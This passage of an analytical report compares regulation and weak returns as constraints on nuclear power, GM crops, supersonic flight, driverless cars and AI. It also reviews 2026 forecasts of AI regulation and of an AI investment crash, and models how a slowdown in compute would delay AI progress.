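(101.2 ÷ 51.8 gigawatts) × (91.1% ÷ 56.3% of full output) = 1.95 × 1.62 ≈ 3.2

Much of the growth came from 47 reactors that regulators had approved before 1977, as the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* explains. The halt in construction was therefore slow to limit use. Its effect appeared mainly in nuclear power's share of US electricity, which stopped growing at about 20% around 1990 and was 17% in 2025.

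### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much per unit of capacity as those begun ten years earlier, after inflation, according to IFP, a think tank. Estimates of regulation's part in such increases differ enormously:

| Estimate | What it measures | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Total cost of a US plant in the 1970s, after inflation | Four times the original cost |
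| Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus | Construction cost of reactors unfinished at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, compared with earlier ones | Up to 2.8 times the earlier cost |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Direct cost of the containment building, 1976–2017 | About 30% of the increase |

The highest estimate comes from the physicist Bernard Cohen (1990), in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*. He argued that regulators tightened their rules but never loosened them. A study he cites found that the rules increased the steel in a plant by 41% and the piping by 50% during the 1970s. He calculated that the extra labour and materials doubled the cost of a plant, and that longer construction times doubled it again.

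The second doubling depended on high interest rates as well as on regulators. A dollar borrowed 12 years before a plant opened added about $5 to the plant's cost at 15% interest, but would have added only about $1.80 at 5%. Cohen's figures also show that costs differed widely between plants built under the same federal rules. In 1987 labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at a typical plant and $660 at the best ones. *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* attributes much of this gap to rules that changed during construction and forced builders to redo finished work, but poor management could explain part of it.

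In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and poor planning both contributed to those costs. Workers surveyed at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

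The 30% estimate covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, whose direct cost was 3–4% of a plant's total. It also counts only direct interference with construction for safety reasons. Design changes caused roughly another 30% of the building's cost increase, and some of them were also made for safety. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum for that building than to a figure for whole plants.

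Comparisons between countries suggest that the rise in American reactor construction costs was avoidable. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that South Korea built one standard design repeatedly and cut the cost per kilowatt by about half between 1972 and 1997. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of work by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, describes the United States as an outlier among seven countries. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the comparison leaves out interest and uses data selectively. Leaving out interest makes slow construction look cheaper than it was, so the comparison could understate the effect of any delays that regulators caused.

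### Weak demand for reactors

The strongest rival explanation is that utilities no longer needed so many new power stations. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the early 1970s and about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Over the ten years a reactor could take to build, demand would grow 97% at the old rate but 34% at the new one, so a utility that had planned for the old rate would need only about a third of the added capacity it expected. AI developers take a similar risk when they sign computing contracts years ahead.

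About 40% of reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, a point that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat. The decline therefore began before the accident, but regulation may still have contributed to it, because the number of federal guides on reactor design and construction had already grown from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count Pielke cites.

The Three Mile Island accident also seems to have made matters worse. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), companies cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. The paper compares the United States with a weighted combination of other countries and estimates that, without the accident, it could have 200 more reactors today and its reactors would be about three times as powerful. The second estimate is hard to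 believe because no other country has built reactors of that size. The method also cannot easily separate the effects of the accident from those of American electricity demand and interest rates.

Weak demand best explains why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, while regulation better explains why many of the reactors they had already begun became so expensive. Because both problems arose in the same decade, it would be misleading to attribute a single percentage of the slowdown to regulation.

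### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European law has had a much clearer effect on GM crops. The EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and the only one farmers there may now grow is MON810, a maize that resists an insect called the corn borer. Spanish farmers were due to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95% of the EU's GM crop area (Guerrero, 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*). A decade earlier, farmers worldwide were growing more than 180 million hectares of GM crops, over 2,000 times the EU's current area.

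*The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) explains the restrictions on GM crops mainly by who stood to gain or lose. Most GM seed companies were American, while many of the chemical companies that lost pesticide sales to them were European. Environmental groups were powerful, and many consumers distrusted the government's assurances. Retailers could lose business if activists protested outside their shops.

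Consumer opposition is the main rival explanation to regulation, because it could have kept GM food off the market without a ban. Guerrero reports that most Spanish food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them. Some of the decline in planting also happened without a new ban. Spain's GM maize area was about 138,500 hectares in 2013, according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). Water shortages later reduced the total maize area, and MON810 is useful only where the corn borer is a serious pest.

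Nine EU countries chose not to use a 2015 law that let them ban GM crops, but only Spain and Portugal still grow any. Slovakia and the Czech Republic were among the nine, and farmers there last planted MON810, a GM maize, in 2016 (Noisette 2022, *Europe*). A lack of permission cannot explain why they stopped. But EU law also kept newer GM crops off the market, and farmers might have found those more profitable than MON810, which dates from the 1990s.

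Law and weak returns reinforced each other in the EU market for genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2013 Monsanto said it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops there. Seed companies have little reason to develop products for a market they may never enter, so repealing the rules would not immediately give farmers many GM crops to choose from.

European livestock farmers still rely heavily on imported GM soybeans and maize. In December 2025 the EU authorised or renewed four GM crops for food and animal feed, but not for growing, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025). A rule against producing something at home can leave people free to import it. Similarly, a limit on American AI models might lead users to Chinese ones.

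### Supersonic airliners and driverless cars

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and President Trump ordered aviation officials to repeal the ban in June 2025. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argue in *Make America Boom Again* (2016) that the ban stopped companies from developing quieter and cheaper aircraft. Fast flights between New York and Los Angeles might have been a large market.

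Weak returns explain Concorde's failure at least as well as the ban does. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. They may have expected the ban, since officials had proposed it in 1970. But it never covered flights over the ocean, and still only British Airways and Air France ever bought the aircraft. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and used a lot of fuel. No other supersonic airliner was available when the two airlines retired it in 2003, so weak returns helped end supersonic passenger service completely.

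Regulation and weak returns also both slowed driverless taxis. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, when Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. A year later, California suspended the permits of General Motors' Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors kept funding Cruise until December 2024, by which time it had spent more than $10 billion. It said it stopped because of growing competition and the cost of expanding.

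The suspension probably made Cruise harder to fund, but regulation does not fully explain the company's setback. Alphabet's Waymo operated under the same California rules and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. Waymo had a better safety record than Cruise and a parent company that could afford years of losses.

### The two AI funding collapses

Governments were the main funders of AI research when its funding first collapsed. In 1966 a US government report concluded that computer translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and federal agencies cut their support. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain's research council to cut funding for AI at most universities after 1973. The US Defense Department's research agency also reduced its support for AI after Congress passed a spending law that required the department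 to concentrate on research with a direct military use but did not restrict the use of AI.

Companies played a larger part in the AI slowdown of the late 1980s. Many had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and some ran them on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. The Defense Department's research agency again cut AI spending because it doubted the projects would deliver what researchers had promised.

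Useful systems outlasted both collapses. The US Air Force began using the translation program Systran in 1970, four years after the critical report. Digital Equipment Corporation kept using its expert system XCON to configure customers' computer orders because it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. These programs cost little to run compared with today's frontier models, so their owners had little reason to stop using them.

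Research took much longer to recover, but Leicht argues that progress after a slump can be unusually fast because computing power keeps getting cheaper during the slump. A developer that starts again after several years could train a much better model for the same money, so some of the lost progress would only be delayed.

### How well the pattern holds

Railways, telecoms and the older AI programs support the idea that people keep using a technology after a financial crash. Concorde is the clearest counterexample. The difference seems to be whether customers pay enough to cover running costs. A railway line or fibre cable costs little to run compared with building it, but an ageing supersonic aircraft needs fuel and expensive maintenance on every flight. Frontier models currently earn more than they cost to serve, so they are closer to railways in this respect.

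Law has held down the use of some technologies for decades, including GM crops in Europe and supersonic flight over the United States. But American nuclear output more than tripled during a 30-year halt in construction, because the rules mainly affected new reactors. Similarly, a law that stopped developers from releasing new AI models could still allow people to use existing ones more.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats the nuclear accident as a guide to how Americans might react if AI caused significant but not catastrophic damage. But AI companies can respond to new rules much faster than nuclear builders could. Nuclear builders sometimes had to break up finished concrete, which could add years to a project. Anthropic trained a new safety filter and had Fable 5 back on sale in less than three weeks. AI rules would have to be much harder to satisfy, or ban a capability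 outright, to cause delays as long as those in nuclear construction.

### Chosen cases and short-lived chips

These cases cannot show how often law or weak returns slow a technology, because historians and commentators remember them for being dramatic. Many technologies attracted too little investment to have a famous crash, and others may never have reached the market because inventors expected regulators to refuse them. Both groups are hard to count because they leave no figures for a fall in investment or use. Bernauer (2003) compared two of the most controversial technologies of the century when he asked, in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, whether GM crops would follow nuclear power.

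Wang and Chen call comparisons between AI and earlier booms "useful but dangerous", partly because AI has different suppliers and ways of earning money. The lifespan of the assets may matter even more, since rails and fibre-optic cables can last for decades, while cloud companies usually expect AI chips to last five or six years.

Suppose that every chip lasts exactly five years and that companies have doubled their purchases each year, buying 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. They own 31 units in total. If they then stopped buying chips completely, they would lose capacity as follows:

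| Years without new chips | Capacity lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 100% |

A two-year slump would do little damage to existing capacity because most of the chips would still be fairly new. A five-year slump would leave almost none of that capacity, whereas Britain's railways could run for decades on lines built in the 1840s. Both estimates are rough, because companies would keep buying some chips even in a severe slump and could run old ones for longer if customers still paid enough. More efficient models could also serve more people with fewer chips. The buildings and power connections would outlast the chips, so a later investor could restore capacity for less than the first one spent.

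## Forecasts of regulation and of an investment downturn

Forecasters have published far more probabilities for new AI rules than for an AI crash. Nearly all of these forecasts were made before the November elections, the stall in OpenAI's revenue and the worst of the sell-off in neocloud debt.

### The odds of new rules

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of each group saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

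The order against Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, and it would not have counted because Anthropic had already released the model. The hold on GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because it came before the public release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* described it as the government's decision to restrict access, while the White House said OpenAI needed no permission. If the institute counts a request as a restriction, the forecast event happened 16 days after the survey closed.

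Panellists who expected an early restriction cited the European Commission's new powers and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by developers would replace government action.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asks a narrower question in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Only a law or executive order that places a new safety requirement on a private company counts, according to the wording in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*. The forecast stood at 21% in late July, seven weeks after President Trump signed the June order, so most forecasters evidently thought a voluntary framework did not qualify. The export letter to Anthropic was neither a statute nor an executive order, so the question could resolve as "no" even though the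 government held back two frontier models that year.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. In the table, its forecaster numbers are traders.

| Event | Source | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US safety requirement by statute or executive order | Metaculus | 21% | July 2026 | 820 | End of 2026 |
| Federal law, rule or order mandating safety checks for AI models | Metaculus | 25% | October 2025 | Not given | 20 January 2029 |
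| Formal US government veto over frontier deployment | Metaculus | 10% | August 2025 | 72 | End of 2027 |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project | Metaculus | 20% | October 2025 | 82 | End of 2028 (forecasting closes a year earlier) |
| US licence required to develop frontier models | Manifold | 50% | January 2025 | 20 | 2028 |
| Binding US order restricting a model other than Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Manifold | 52% | June 2026 | 23 | End of 2026 |
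| Legal order to OpenAI or xAI to restrict a model | Manifold | 40% | June 2026 | 5 | End of 2026 |

The 50% forecast for licensing is hard to reconcile with the 10% for a veto, because a government that can refuse a licence can usually stop deployment too. The Manifold figures deserve less weight, because Manifold's probability of mandatory testing for frontier models by 2028 was 82% in both January 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that hardly anyone was trading. The Metaculus forecast for mandatory safety checks, by contrast, fell from about 35% in August 2025 to 25% in October.

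A serious accident could change all these odds. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 16%. If Congress would pass a strict law only after such an event, the chance of a strict law by 2031 could be no higher than that.

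### The odds of a crash

Polymarket, where people bet real money, put the chance of an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 at 12% on 23 August. The conditions in its market *AI bubble burst by...?* are severe, requiring at least three events from a list to happen within 90 days. The list includes Nvidia's share price falling to half its record high, a fund of semiconductor shares falling 40%, OpenAI or Anthropic going bankrupt, another company buying OpenAI, and the rent for an H100 chip dropping to $1 an hour. Nvidia's 25.5% fall in November was well short of half, and H100 rents had risen over the year. OpenAI could run short of money, close products and accept a rescue from new investors without meeting any of these conditions.

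In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. The bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.7%. A crash requires at least two of three figures to fall below a threshold: $1.6 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue, $400 million for Anthropic's annual revenue, and $8.5 billion for Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. Remmelt has in effect lost, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above their thresholds. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was more than 40 times its annual threshold.

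*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies' value per employee would be $13 million or less in 2026, compared with $14.2 million at the time. The panel has not forecast a downturn directly. A fall to $13 million would be only 8%, and fast hiring could cause it without investors losing confidence.

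None of these questions covers the chance that AI capex or a developer's revenue will fall, or that a leading developer will need a rescue. The 20% chance of a government takeover could include the chance of a rescue, but officials might also take over a healthy company for national security reasons.

### Why these odds cannot be ranked

No forecast here compares regulation with weak returns directly. A 50% chance of a restricted release looks four times as large as a 12% chance of a crash, but the first covers about four and a half years and the second only 130 days. With a constant risk over time, the yearly chances are:

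restricted release: 1 − 0.50^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 14%

crash: 1 − 0.88^(365 ÷ 130) ≈ 30%

The order reverses. But the 30% is unreliable, because converting a short-term price to a yearly chance turns a small error into a large one. If the true chance by December were 6%, the yearly chance would be 16%.

The events also differ greatly in size. A one-week restriction on a single model in the EU could be enough for the panel's question to resolve yes, while the Polymarket question would resolve yes only after one of the worst collapses in the history of the technology industry.

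The probabilities also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slump by 2030, and that a slump would cut the chance of a restricted release to 20%, because politicians lose interest when AI stalls, as Leicht argues. If the overall chance of a restriction is 50%, the chance without a slump is:

(0.50 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 63%

Anyone confident that the boom will continue should therefore expect more regulation than the panel's headline figure indicates. The two constraints would be easier to compare if the same forecasters estimated how much each will reduce deployment by the same date.

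### What the banks expect companies to spend

Investment banks forecast AI spending but usually don't give the probability that it will fall. Asianet Newsable reports that UBS expects AI capex to grow by only 7% in 2028, after 40% in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects a similar slowdown, with spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds growing by 93% in 2026, 61% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, according to The Tribune's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. The dollar amounts are in Lichtenberg (2026), *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*.

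| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, AI capex | $1.0tn | $1.4tn | $1.5tn |
| Morgan Stanley, hyperscalers and neoclouds, including data-centre leases | $0.98tn | $1.58tn | $1.8tn |

Both banks have a financial interest in the boom because they earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds. In its report, Morgan Stanley also says Nvidia offers the best balance of risk and reward in the sector, although it expects nearly 92% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue to depend on demand for AI infrastructure.

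Growth of 14% would still make 2028 a record year. Morgan Stanley expects companies to add 39 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2028, up from 32 gigawatts in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. A slowdown of this kind would lower chip makers' share prices long before it reduced the use of AI.

Politics may also have shifted some of the spending to earlier years. In July Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts for five large companies by 9% for 2027 and 10% for 2028. 莊 reports in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選* that the main reason was a rise of about a fifth in costs related to AI chips. The bank also thought companies were starting data centres early because of public opposition and uncertainty about the 2028 presidential election. If so, part of the slowdown expected in 2028 will reflect this earlier spending rather than disappointing returns.

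The same July report projected that the five companies would have about 117 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected all the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The two figures may count capacity differently, but the bank is far more optimistic than the panel was.

Among the many risks Morgan Stanley lists is the gap between the companies' cash flow and their spending, which it expects to be widest in 2027. In a test of higher borrowing costs, earnings at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fall from 31 times their interest bill to 12 times, which is still comfortable. Earnings at Oracle and SpaceX fall from 4 times to 1.8. The bank also projects that US data centres will lack about a third of the 97 gigawatts of power they need through 2028. Companies might keep buying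 chips for a while that they can't power, and spending would then overstate the growth in deployment.

UBS would reconsider its forecast if revenue growth slowed, capacity sat idle, financing conditions worsened for hyperscalers, larger investments stopped producing better models, or more efficient algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing power. More efficient algorithms could cut investment while deployment grew, because developers could serve more people with the chips they already had.

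### How a funding cut would slow AI progress

The effect could be much larger on future models than on current ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on future models using METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power for research and training also grew exponentially.

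In their model, a system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computing power too. More money for chips therefore helps twice, and a cut hurts twice. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the result is:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research computing power

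Halving the growth rate of computing power would stretch the doubling time for task length from seven months to fourteen. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a working month of 21 days requires 4.4 doublings, which would take about five years instead of two and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. That delay is longer because the 80% milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it has to happen after the slowdown. OpenAI was still planning to expand when it made these projections, and a funding crisis would presumably cause longer delays.

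The evidence for the theoretical model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms throughout. Time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If the levelling off continued, progress would slow even with steady funding.

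The model's most disputable assumption is that computing power is the only limit on better algorithms, which rules out AI systems that speed up AI research without more chips. If such systems can find better algorithms with fewer experiments, a funding cut would slow progress much less than the model predicts.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how a slowdown without a crash would affect progress. Its figures for new capacity, added to a total of about 30 gigawatts in 2025, imply that total capacity grows 62% in 2027 and 47% in 2028. If research computing grew at the same rates, the model's rate of progress would fall by about a fifth, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly nine months. This estimate ignores better chips, which would reduce the effect, and the bank's figures do not all cover the same companies.

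### How good past forecasts were

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

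Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The government held back models in 2026 because of their hacking ability, so forecasters who underestimated that ability had less reason to expect the holds.

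The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Forecasts of regulation have a different record:

| Event and deadline | Source and date | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law that substantively regulates AI, before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final forecast | 1% | No |
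| US or California licences to train large models, before 2026 | Metaculus, October 2024 | 10% | No |
| The same | Manifold, January 2025 | 24% | No |
| Presidential order for review of models ahead of release, before 1 June 2026 | Prediction market, 9 May 2026 | 18% | No |
| The same, before 1 July 2026 | Prediction market, 9 May 2026 | 38% | Yes, if voluntary review counts |
| US export controls on some generative AI software, before 2027 | Manifold, April 2026 | 22% | Apparently yes, in June |

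The low forecasts for statutes were right. The 1% forecast comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, which excluded executive orders and new agency rules under existing laws. The government's real interventions in 2026 came from the executive branch, so the question did not count them.

Executive action was much harder to predict. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026) records that the market price for an order by the end of the year rose from 37% to 66% on 5 May, after reports that the White House was considering one. It fell to 48% the next day, after news that developers had signed voluntary testing agreements. Trump signed the order on 2 June, two days too late for bets on an order before 1 June. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, thezvi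 recalls that the order had seemed dead for several days before the signing.

Traders may then have overreacted to the Fable 5 order. They put a 52% chance, five days after the order, on a binding order against another American model by the end of the year. No such order was publicly known by early December. Six past forecasts are too few to show a reliable bias, but they give some reason to trust low odds for an act of Congress more than any precise odds for a decision by the president or the Commerce Department.

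Predictions of a crash have so far been early. In January 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash "highly likely", though not guaranteed. OpenAI was then reportedly seeking a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualised revenue. By December it was seeking $1.25 trillion, or 25 times revenue. Investors had become more cautious about how much they would pay for each dollar of revenue, but they still valued the company at about 50% more than in January.

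If forecasters continue to underestimate AI, they are probably underestimating the chance of regulation and overestimating the chance of a slump, because more capable models can do more damage and should also be easier to sell. The claim about sales is weaker after this autumn, when OpenAI released a better model and its revenue did not grow.
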